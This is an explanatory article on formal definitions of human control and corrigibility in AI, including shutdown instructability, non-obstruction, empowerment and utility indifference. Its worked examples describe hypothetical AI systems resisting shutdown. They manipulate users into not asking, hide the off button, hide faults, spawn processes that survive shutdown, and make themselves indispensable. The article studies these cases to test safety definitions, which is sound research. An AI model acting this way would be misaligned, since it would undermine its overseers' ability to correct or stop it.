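# Defining human control over AI by counterfactual dependence and by human empowerment

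## What it means to define human control with a formula

Human control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system means, roughly, that people decide what the system does and can correct it or switch it off. Laws and company rules describe this control in words. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to define it with a formula, using ideas from two older fields. One idea, from the study of causation, is that a person controls an outcome if it would have been different had the person chosen differently. The other, from information theory, the mathematics of communication, is a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person can bring about.

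The running example in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Its user can tell it to continue or to shut down. The chatbot can undermine her control in two ways. It can ignore her instruction, for instance by opening a new chat window to continue the conversation. Or it can steer the conversation until she no longer asks to leave, and then do exactly as she says. *Human Control* therefore requires that the chatbot follow her instructions fully, so that the outcome follows her choice, and that it not inappropriately influence her decision to leave, so that the choice is her own. Much of the difficulty is in defining "inappropriately", since a chatbot that truthfully mentions the time of the last bus also influences her decision.

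AI safety researchers call a system that accepts correction in this spirit "corrigible". Soares and colleagues defined the term in 2015, in a passage that Carey and Everitt quote. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it even while it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, so any agent it creates must also be corrigible.

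That definition is clear enough to argue about but too loose to calculate with. To know whether a system *attempts* to manipulate anyone, a tester would have to know what it intends. Carey and Everitt therefore defined a variant, shutdown instructability, by the system's behavior and its consequences. A tester can check these without access to the system's internals, and the definition let Carey and Everitt prove results about any system that meets it. A formula can also be used directly in training. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added an estimate of human empowerment to an assistant's reward. Training relies more on the formula than a proof or a test does, because the system learns from the number and not from what its designers meant by it.

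### Causal models and interventions

The causal formulas use structural causal models. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) builds such a model from four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

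We start with two variables for the chatbot. R is the user's request, with R = 1 for "carry on" and R = 0 for "shut down". Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the chatbot keeps running and Y = 0 if it stops. An obedient chatbot has the equation Y = R, so if the user asks it to carry on, R = 1 and Y = 1. To find out what would have happened had she asked it to stop, we replace whatever normally produces R with the constant 0, leave every other equation alone, and solve again. This operation is called an intervention, and Pearl writes it as do(R = 0). Here it gives Y = 0. Y therefore counterfactually depends on R, which means that the outcome would have been different had the request been different. If the chatbot's equation were Y = 1, it would keep running whatever the user asked, so the same intervention would change nothing and there would be no dependence.

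When chance plays a part, the intervention yields a probability for each outcome instead of a single answer, written P(y | do(x)).

Setting a variable is different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob and the gas supply set the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If someone overrides the system and holds the flame at low by other means, such as lighting kerosene, the meat comes out rare even though the knob still points to high. A cook who saw a low flame might infer that somebody had turned the knob down, but a cook who had set the flame by hand could infer nothing about the knob from it. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats acting on a variable and observing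 it as fundamentally different operations, because acting on a variable removes every arrow that leads into it in the causal graph.

This removal of arrows greatly affects what counts as human control. Suppose the chatbot model has two more variables. W is what the user wants on her own account, 1 to stay and 0 to leave, and M is 1 if the chatbot talks her into staying and 0 if it does not. Suppose also that the persuasion always works, so that R = 1 whenever W = 1 or M = 1. The user wants to leave, the chatbot persuades her to stay, she asks it to continue, and it does. Under do(R = 0), the chatbot stops. The outcome depends perfectly on her request, even though the chatbot produced that request, because the intervention deletes the equation through which the persuasion worked. But if we intervene on W instead and M stays at 1, the chatbot continues whether W is 0 or 1. A definition of control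 by counterfactual dependence is therefore incomplete until it specifies which variable to change.

One could also change what the chatbot does and look at the effect on the user's request. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. Carey and Everitt treat it as a function from what the agent can observe at each decision to what it then does. Measuring a policy's *influence* requires another policy to compare it with, and a common choice is the null policy, under which the AI does nothing. If the user would have asked to leave had the chatbot been silent, but asks to stay when it follows its actual policy, the difference measures the chatbot's influence on her. The null policy is an awkward baseline in some settings, because a chatbot that falls silent halfway through a conversation also affects its user.

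### When it would have happened anyway

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Hume expressed the idea that causes make a difference in a sentence in 1748, and David Lewis developed it into a theory in 1973. In Lewis's theory, event E causally depends on event C if E would occur if C occurred, and would not occur if C did not. Lewis ruled out reasoning backwards from the supposed event to its causes. If we suppose that the user had asked to leave, we can't conclude that the chatbot must have been less persuasive. The past is held fixed, much as it is under do().

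Lewis also saw that an effect can have a cause without depending on it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. Lewis tried to handle such backups by linking causes to effects through chains of dependence, which works in some cases. If a second assassin lowers his gun on seeing the first one fire, then by the time the bullet is in the air, the victim's death does depend on that bullet. But Billy's rock is on its way the whole time Suzy's is in the air, so the shattering never comes to depend on her rock, and no chain of dependence connects it to her throw.

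Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles the case by holding some facts fixed. His model has a variable for each throw and another for each hit. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit, an equation that *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) spells out. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. If only Suzy's throw is removed, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, and if that fact is held fixed when Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives. Her throw therefore counts as a cause, while Billy's does not, because removing his throw alone never saves the bottle, whichever actual facts are held fixed. In general, Halpern allows any set of variables to be held fixed, but only at their actual values, and he requires that the cause contain nothing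 superfluous. He knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, so he settles for showing that his is useful.

Halpern's definition is less obviously useful for control. Suppose an assistant books a flight to Rome because its user asked for Rome, but would have overridden any other request and booked Rome anyway. If we hold the override fixed at "not used", as it actually was, the request counts as a cause of the booking, even though the user had no say over where she was going. In this case, the plain test of whether the outcome would have been different seems closer to what people mean by control, while Halpern's definition seems closer to what they mean by having brought something about.

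### The intervener who never has to act

In the Rome case the override guards the outcome, but it can also guard the choice. Philosophers long considered it nearly self-evident that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and tried to refute it with a story.

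In an example from Frankfurt, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and he is very good at telling which way Jones will go, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will use whatever is needed to change the decision, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet everything happened just as it would have without Black, and Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

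A common reply, which the course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call the flicker of freedom, focuses on the twitch. Black needs some early sign, and Jones can still produce it or not, so Jones keeps a thin alternative. Other philosophers keep alternatives as a requirement. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will. An agent must act on beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives, and its beliefs and desires must be the causes that make the difference to what it does. Daniel Dennett had offered Martin Luther as a counterexample, because Luther said he could do no other and people still regard his stand as free. List thinks Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to, because he would have had to abandon his values.

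Frankfurt's case is a problem for a formula however the dispute over responsibility is settled. If a chatbot takes Black's place, it watches its user and persuades her to stay only when she is about to leave, so M = 1 when W = 0 and M = 0 when W = 1. Today she wants to stay, so the chatbot doesn't persuade her. She asks it to carry on, and it does. If we intervene on her request with do(R = 0), the chatbot stops, so her request controls the outcome. If we intervene on her wants with do(W = 0), the chatbot persuades her to stay and keeps running, so her wants do not control the outcome. But if we also hold the persuasion at its actual value of zero, as Halpern would allow, she leaves, so her wants matter again. This third result fits Frankfurt's judgement that the choice was Jones's own. All three results come from the same model, so anyone defining control has to choose among them.

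### Measuring what a person can bring about

Dependence concerns one choice and one outcome. The second group of formulas measures, in bits, the range of outcomes a person could bring about.

In information theory, the entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it, given by H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values x. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from four equally likely cards has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left about Y once X is known. Suppose a user flips a fair coin to choose between telling a chatbot to "carry on" and telling it to "shut down". If the chatbot obeys, knowing her request removes all uncertainty about what it does, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the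 chatbot keeps running whatever she asks, the mutual information is 0.

The mutual information is also 0 if the chatbot is perfectly obedient and the user always happens to say "carry on", because neither her request nor the outcome ever varies. Channel capacity measures what she could do rather than what she usually does. It is the largest mutual information over every possible way of choosing the requests, and communication engineers use it for the most information that a channel can reliably carry from sender to receiver. For the obedient chatbot, the capacity is 1 bit whatever the user's habits. If the chatbot randomly does the opposite of what she asks 11 times in 100, the capacity drops to about half a bit. If it *always* does the opposite, the capacity is 1 bit again, because capacity measures how reliably her requests affect the outcome, not whether she gets what she asked for.

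In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this to the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later perceives. They were not thinking of AI assistants. They wanted a single measure of being well placed that would fit any creature, where earlier ones were specific: sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee, money in the bank for a person. What these have in common, they argued, is that more of each means more options. Simply counting the available actions would not do, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. So they defined empowerment as

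E = max I(A; Y), taken over all probability distributions p(a),

where A is a sequence of n actions and Y is the state of the agent's sensors n steps later. The sensors are there for a reason. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect of it, Klyubin and colleagues do not count it as control. An agent with no control over what it senses has an empowerment of zero.

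A person stands in a hall with four doors. One leads to the kitchen, one to the study, and the other two to the garden. An introduction also titled *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, because knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. The doors lead to three places, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, rather than the 2 bits that counting doors would give. This is the maximum over all the ways the person could choose among the doors. Someone who picked them evenly would end up in the garden half the time, which gives only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58, the person has to go to each place a third of the time, for example by using each garden door half as often as the other doors. Locking one garden door wouldn't change the person's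 empowerment, but locking the kitchen door would reduce it to 1 bit.

The distribution that achieves the maximum is used to score the situation, not to model what the person will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this point explicitly. Salge and colleagues also stress that empowerment concerns potential influence, and they tie it to Pearl's interventions, since one finds the channel by setting the action directly and observing what follows.

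Both kinds of formula apply to the hall, but they measure different things. Counterfactual dependence is about the walk the person actually took. If they went to the kitchen, they would have ended up elsewhere by choosing another door, but if they reached the garden by its left-hand door, they would also have reached it by the right-hand one. Empowerment is a score for the hall before anyone has moved. Klyubin and colleagues compute it for an agent that is free to perform any sequence of actions, so the score is still log₂ 3 even if a friend has persuaded the person never to set foot in the garden.

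## A definition built on shutdown: would the AI obey a human who changed their mind?

People change their minds, so an AI that helps with what someone wants today may hinder them next year. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed judging an AI by how it would affect a person under each goal they might have, not just their current one.

The proposal is easiest to picture as a graph. Possible goals lie along the horizontal axis, and the height of a line shows how well the person could expect to do if they pursued each one. With the AI off, the line is fairly flat, because people can make moderate progress on their own toward most things they might care about. Turning on an AI that only wants to make paperclips produces a second line, with a spike at "paperclips" and almost nothing elsewhere. Turner calls an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on doesn't lower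 the line at any goal in the set:

V(on, g) ≥ V(off, g) for every goal g in the set,

where V(on, g) is how well the person would expect to do, by the standard of g, if they pursued g with the AI on. They pursue it with the abilities they actually have, so an AI might obstruct a child without obstructing an expert. The choice of goals also matters. Few people would object to an AI that obstructs torture, and every AI obstructs the goal that nobody should ever turn on an AI.

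Suppose a person can make rice or pasta for dinner on their own. An AI could also make pancakes, but once it is on, it decides the menu. If it always makes pancakes, it obstructs anyone who would have preferred rice or pasta. Always making a different dish would obstruct someone else, because dinner still wouldn't depend on what the person likes. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the person's tastes and their dinner is zero. The AI could fix this by asking the person what they want and making that.

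Turner treats manipulation similarly. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes, and would have got blue ones whatever their taste had been, the AI has probably manipulated them. It has also obstructed most of the tastes they might have had. Non-obstruction therefore has no separate clause about manipulation, and it rules out manipulation only when the person ends up worse off according to one of the goals in the set.

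Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason to want corrigible AI. Michael Dennis conjectured in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to get non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt tested both ideas in a mathematical model with a single shutdown request.

### From the AI's first action to the human's welfare

The model is a causal chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The AI first takes an action D₁, such as steering a conversation. The human then makes a request H (called R in the earlier chatbot model), where H = 0 means "shut down" and H = 1 means "carry on". The AI responds with D₂. S is 0 if the AI actually stops, and U, the human's utility, measures how good the result is for them.

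D₂ and S are separate because an AI can try to stop and fail. If it used D₁ to set up other programs that carry on its work, S is 0 only when those have stopped too. The separation also allows for cases where a human pulls the plug, which stops the AI whatever it chooses at D₂. The model has only one request, but Carey and Everitt regard it as a snapshot of a longer interaction, where D₁ represents everything the AI has done so far.

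In their version of the chatbot, a variable L records whether more conversation would be good for the user (L = 1) or bad for her (L = 0), and the two are equally likely. If the chatbot keeps running (S = 1), she gets +1 when L = 1 and −1 when L = 0. If it shuts down (S = 0), she gets 0. Her utility is therefore U = S(2L − 1). If the chatbot leaves her alone, she asks for whatever is good for her, so her request H equals L. If it manipulates her, she asks for the opposite. In either case, the chatbot can then obey her or do the reverse, which gives four simple policies.

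| Policy | When leaving is better for her | When staying is better for her | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, obey | She asks to leave, it stops: 0 | She asks to stay, it runs: +1 | +½ |
| Manipulate her, obey | She asks to stay, it runs: −1 | She asks to leave, it stops: 0 | −½ |
| Leave her alone, do the reverse | She asks to leave, it runs: −1 | She asks to stay, it stops: 0 | −½ |
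| Manipulate her, do the reverse | She asks to stay, it stops: 0 | She asks to leave, it runs: +1 | +½ |

Carey and Everitt call the policy in the top row "respect-obey" and the one in the bottom row "manipulate-invert". The two are equally good for the user, even though manipulate-invert distorts every request she makes and then disobeys it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's definition of control has three conditions. An AI is *obedient* if

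P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

If we use the do() operator to set the request to "shut down" by hand, the AI is certain to shut down. This covers requests that the human would never make. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form, in which the AI only has to follow the shutdown requests that actually occur. A chatbot with no off switch would pass the weaker test if its user always asked it to carry on.

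The human is *vigilant* if

E[U | pa] < E[U₍S=0₎ | pa] implies H = 0.

Here E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. pa is the information the human has when making the request, and U₍S=0₎ is the utility they would get if an intervention made the AI shut down. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, shutdown would be better than what the AI is actually going to do. They may also ask at other times, so someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant too. Carey and Everitt require the AI's policy to *ensure*, with probability 1, that the human is vigilant.

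An AI could meet both conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a town's power grid in such a way that leaving it on costs the residents 2 units of utility and shutting it down costs them 10. Vigilant residents have no need to ask for shutdown, so an obedient AI carries on. The third condition, *caution*, closes this loophole by requiring

E[U₍S=0₎] ≥ 0,

where zero is whatever level of utility counts as neutral. The power-grid AI fails, since shutting it down gives −10.

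A policy that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*, and Carey and Everitt prove that any such policy is beneficial, meaning E[U] ≥ 0. In outline, they consider each state of information the human might be in. If shutdown would be better than letting the AI proceed, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient AI complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. If shutdown would not be better, letting the AI proceed is worth at least as much. Averaged over all these states, the human does at least as well as they would if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

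Other definitions are weaker. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an AI as not resisting shutdown if it eventually reaches a shutdown state that it can't leave. An AI can meet this definition even if it stalls first or improperly influences the decision to shut it down. The paper therefore describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced.

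This work is entirely theoretical. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reprints it as a chapter, contains no experiments on AI systems. The theorem assumes that the user is vigilant and does not establish how often real users are.

### An AI that shuts down without listening

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt consider an alternative called *shutdown alignment*. A shutdown-aligned AI shuts down in every situation where a vigilant human would have to ask it to, whether or not anyone does. If it is also cautious, nearly the same proof shows that it is beneficial. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but manipulate-invert is shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable. Its manipulation flips the user's request, and it flips the request back to work out what is good for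 her, so it stops whenever stopping is better for her.

Manipulate-invert is not shutdown instructable, because it fails obedience. If we set the request to "shut down", the chatbot keeps running. The policy still satisfies vigilance. When leaving would be better for the user, the chatbot manipulates her into asking it to stay, then does the reverse and stops. She gets 0, exactly what a forced shutdown would give her, so the formula doesn't require her to request shutdown. Only obedience separates this policy from the respectful one.

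Carey and Everitt also give conditions under which a shutdown-aligned AI must ensure that the human is vigilant and follow the shutdown requests that actually occur. The conditions are that the AI is cautious, doesn't shut down indiscriminately, and reliably controls whether it shuts down, and that it is never sure enough of the human's values to rule out that shutdown is better when the human asks for it or isn't vigilant. The result doesn't apply to manipulate-invert, because it is certain of what the user's request reveals.

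Such certainty can be misplaced. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, designers give an AI the goal of maximizing a human's utility, which it must infer from what the human does. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an operator has one of three preferences and the AI chooses among three matching actions. The AI expects manipulation to shift the operator's report by one place, so it manipulates the operator and then corrects for the shift. If it is right about the shift, the operator's expected utility is above ⅔. If the operator instead reports honestly even under manipulation, the correction introduces an error and the expected utility is −⅔, worse than the 0 from shutting down. If the AI followed the report without manipulating the operator, the expected utility would be ⅔ with either kind of operator.

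### Changing the user's mind

Carey and Everitt model a change of mind by replacing two equations, one for the human's utility and one for the human's requests. For example, if the user comes to like the chatbot, her utility from talking to it goes up, and she may stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after each of them, E[U] ≥ E[U₍S=0₎], which means that leaving the AI running must be at least as good for the changed human as shutting it down.

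Manipulate-invert fails this test. Suppose the user stops caring about the conversation and just wants the chatbot to obey her. Carey and Everitt don't give the new payoffs in full, but their results follow if she gets +1 when it does as she asks and −1 when it doesn't. The chatbot still does the reverse of every request, so she gets −1 every time. If an intervention forced it to shut down, it would match her request half the time, for an average of 0. Since −1 is less than 0, the chatbot obstructs her. The respectful chatbot would give her +1.

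Their main theorem connects the definitions by showing that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant after it in every case where they were vigilant before.

One direction of the proof reuses the earlier argument. Changing what the human wants does not affect how the AI responds to a request that we set by hand, so an obedient AI stays obedient. We assume the human stays vigilant. Therefore, leaving the AI on is at least as good as shutting it down.

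For the other direction, suppose the AI might ignore a shutdown request in some situation. Carey and Everitt imagine a human who makes that request in that situation and loses a large amount α whenever the AI keeps running against instructions. If α is large enough, leaving the AI on is worse than shutting it down, however rare the disobedience and however useful the AI is otherwise. A similar argument, also using a large penalty, applies to an AI that allows lapses in vigilance. Carey and Everitt conclude that the conditions have to be this strict, because under any weaker conditions some possible human would be harmed by failing to control the AI.

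The theorem partly confirms Dennis's conjecture. But it leaves out caution, so the AI that took over the power grid counts as non-obstructive, since −2 is better than −10. Turner's original version would have counted this AI as obstructive. He compared turning an AI on with leaving it off, and if the town was at 0 before anyone turned this one on, −2 is a loss. Carey and Everitt instead compare leaving the AI running with shutting it down after D₁, when it has already made itself indispensable.

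The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance is partly common sense. If a user comes to dislike a chatbot but keeps telling it to carry on out of habit, it can't help her if it waits for instructions. But the restriction also leaves out cases in which the chatbot is the reason she doesn't ask it to stop.

The chatbot modeled on Frankfurt's Black persuades its user to stay only when she is about to leave. Suppose that, in the model, staying is always better for this user. She always asks to stay, so the chatbot never persuades her. It is shutdown instructable because it would stop if she asked, she is vigilant, and shutting it down would do no harm. Now suppose she changes her mind, so that leaving would be better for her. The chatbot persuades her to ask to stay, and she gets −1, where shutdown would have given her 0. This is plainly obstruction, since the chatbot would still obey a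 request to shut down but makes sure she never makes one. The theorem doesn't cover this case because she is no longer vigilant. It misses only changes of mind that the original model had ruled out. If that model had included even a small chance that she would be better off leaving, the chatbot would not have been shutdown instructable, because vigilance has to hold with probability 1.

### Manipulation that pays for itself

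Carey and Everitt's main worry about manipulation is that a powerful AI will use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid being switched off. They argue that the definition excludes all three. An AI isn't cautious if it has arranged for something terrible to happen on shutdown, and a user isn't vigilant if the AI has deceived them into leaving it on when shutdown would be better.

They acknowledge that an AI that meets all three conditions can still manipulate a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as this comes with enough benefits that leaving the AI on is still better than shutting it down. In their example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human has no need to ask for shutdown, because the cure outweighs the harm.

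An AI could even manipulate someone *into* being vigilant, provided it did enough good elsewhere. Some researchers would forbid an AI to encourage its own shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem asks for agents that try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause it, because encouraging shutdown may be acceptable when the AI's own actions would lead to catastrophe. Vigilance likewise sets no limit on unnecessary requests to shut down.

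Carey and Everitt's definition does less to rule out withholding information than they suggest. Suppose an AI runs a machine that develops a fault one day in ten. A day's running is worth +1 normally and −5 with a fault, and shutting down is worth 0. A warning light tells the operator about faults in time for her to shut the machine down, so her average is 0.9. If the AI covers the light, she can't tell which days have faults, and running the machine is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. That is still better than shutting down, so given what she knows, she is right not to ask for a shutdown. She is vigilant, and the AI is obedient and cautious, yet she has lost more than half the value because the AI hid the faults from her. Vigilance depends on how people act on the information they have, even if the AI has withheld some of it. Concealment violates the definition only if it makes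 leaving the AI on worse overall than shutting it down.

### A safeguard that needs to know what people want

Carey and Everitt turn the definition into an algorithm, which they call constrained optimisation. The designers pick any reward R, such as minutes of conversation, and the algorithm finds the policy that maximizes E[R] subject to three constraints:

P(C = 0) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, and E[U₍S=0₎] ≥ 0,

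where C is 0 if the human is vigilant and 1 if not. The result is shutdown instructable by construction, provided that some policy satisfies the constraints. Earlier methods, including those that make an AI indifferent to shutdown requests, achieve this only under strong assumptions.

Two of the three constraints are hard to apply because they refer to U, the human's true utility. Checking whether someone is vigilant requires knowing when shutdown would be better for them, and checking caution requires knowing how good shutdown would be. But designers who knew U could build an AI to maximize it, and would have much less need for human instructions. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people when the designers get the utility function wrong. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and accept that an algorithm that needs U as an input is not a satisfactory solution.

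Carey and Everitt reply that the definition is still a useful target, because it specifies more precisely what methods that don't need U would have to achieve. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of them, or developers could train an AI to spell out the consequences of its plans. Tools for inspecting a model's internals might detect lies. To make an AI cautious, developers could reward it for keeping its effects small or reversible, which doesn't require knowing exactly what people value. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is so demanding, and they leave to later work the question of when a method comes close enough. They add that even if designers knew U, shutdown instructability could still help with non-obstruction.

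Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Unplugging a simple system is enough. A sudden stop could be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other AIs. Carey and Everitt write that the AI would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also objects to the dependence on U and tries to do without it. In the basic version of his model, an assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It receives five separate scores for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure on safety. Nayebi proves that the best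 policy for such an assistant is always to wait for approval.

Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. An assistant can defer to a human perfectly and still do harm on average, for instance if the human approves the wrong things, while another can do good and ignore the human. To show that his own design is beneficial, Nayebi therefore assumes that shutdown does no harm on average and that the human is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the AI to ensure this vigilance. He then applies their theorem. The assistant no longer has to calculate the human's utility, but the guarantee that it is beneficial still depends on that utility.

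Nayebi's assistant contributes to vigilance mainly by being honest. His definition of honesty applies to each sentence separately, so the assistant gets full marks if everything it says is true. A chatbot could list every good reason to stay, never mention the time of the last bus, and still get full marks, because the definition doesn't penalize omissions.

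## Objectives that tell the AI to ignore its influence on the human's decision

To enforce vigilance, designers have to know what the human wants. An older approach changes the AI's reward so that the AI gains nothing by influencing the human's decision, and its formula doesn't include what the human wants. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) pictured someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A capable AI would have reason to seize control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong then imagined an AI that was indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

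In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for reward functions that would make an AI shut down safely when someone pressed a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds that the AI should want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself.

### Compensating the AI for shutting down

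Suppose a chatbot earns one point per minute of conversation. If the "end chat" button is visible, its user presses it half the time. Otherwise, she talks for another 10 minutes on average. The chatbot could hide the button so well that she almost never finds it, but this would shorten the conversation by one minute. Leaving the button visible earns an average of ½ × 10 = 5 points and hiding it earns about 9, so a chatbot that maximizes its reward hides the button.

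Utility indifference pays the AI compensation when the user asks it to shut down. The designers write two reward functions, Rᴺ for normal operation and Rˢ for shutdown. As before, H = 1 means "carry on" and H = 0 means "shut down". The compensation is

f = E[Rᴺ | H = 1] − E[Rˢ | H = 0],

which is the difference between what the AI expects to earn when the user tells it to carry on and when she tells it to stop. Its expected total is then

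P(H = 1) · E[Rᴺ | H = 1] + P(H = 0) · (E[Rˢ | H = 0] + f) = E[Rᴺ | H = 1].

The shutdown rewards cancel and the two probabilities add up to 1, so the total no longer depends on how likely the user is to ask for shutdown. If Rˢ is 0 when the chatbot stops, leaving the button alone is worth 10 points, either from conversation or from compensation. Hiding the button is worth only 9, so the chatbot leaves it alone.

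The compensation also cancels penalties that the designers wanted to keep. Suppose the chatbot can open a second window, which adds two minutes of conversation and stays open after the user ends the chat. The designers set Rˢ to −100 if anything is still running after a shutdown request. But the compensation rises to 12 − (−100) = 112, which makes up for the penalty. The second window is worth 12 points, so the chatbot opens it. More generally, Carey and Everitt explain that a utility-indifferent AI effectively assumes that no shutdown instruction can come, so it may create other programs that nobody can stop.

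Another weakness is that E[Rᴺ | H = 1] averages over only the conversations that the user chooses to continue. Suppose half of her conversations would last 15 minutes and half would last 5, and she is equally likely to end either kind. If the chatbot persuades her to end every conversation that would be short, the ones she continues all last 15 minutes. Its score rises from 10 to 15, although it spends less time talking to her. The formula therefore rewards the chatbot for causing some requests to end the conversation, although it was meant to make the chatbot neutral about them.

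### Setting the request by hand

Causal indifference avoids both problems by setting the request with do() instead of conditioning on it. The AI maximizes

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)].

The chatbot prepares for both requests, and its score doesn't depend on which one the user is likely to make. Urging her to end short conversations doesn't raise its score, because do(H = 1) makes all of them continue. The table compares four things the chatbot might do first. In the last row, it flatters the user, which lengthens the conversation by half a minute and makes her forget that she meant to leave.

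| First action | Ordinary reward | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Hide the button | about 9 | 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Open a second window | 7 | 12 | 12 − 100 = −88 |
| Flatter the user | about 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 + 0 = 10.5 |

Causal indifference rules out the second window but not the flattery, because the chatbot still gains half a minute from flattering the user, even though it gains nothing from her forgetting to leave as a result. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case in which both kinds of indifferent AI manipulate the human for an arbitrarily small bonus and then obey. The human's average utility is −¼, less than they would get by shutting the AI down. Carey and Everitt also prove that indifferent AIs can be safe, but only by assuming that indifference leaves the human vigilant.

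*Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) shows how to imitate do() with a three-sided die. On one rare roll, a hidden mechanism jams the shutdown button; on another, equally rare, it presses the button; otherwise it does nothing. The AI earns reward only on the two rare rolls, when physical force on the button makes no difference, so it has no reason to press the button or guard it.

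Taylor describes two problems with this design. First, on the rolls that count, the AI can learn nothing about what the humans wanted from the state of the button, so it acts as if the two were unrelated. Another agent could exploit this by selling it a bet that pays only if the button goes down when nobody has touched it. Second, when the button jams, people who tried to press it may turn to more forceful ways of shutting the AI down, such as bombs. The AI is neutral only about the button, and it earns its normal reward precisely when the button has jammed, so it has a reason to stop these people, for instance by manipulating them psychologically.

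A reader's comment on Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) shows how an AI can ignore signs that a shutdown is coming. Someone flips a coin, the AI makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then a human presses a button if the coin came up heads. The AI is rewarded for making a paperclip if the button is pressed and a staple if it isn't, so it would do best to look at the coin. But when the AI's objective sets the button with do(), the AI can't use the coin to predict whether the button will be pressed. If the reward for paperclips is even slightly higher, the AI always makes paperclips.

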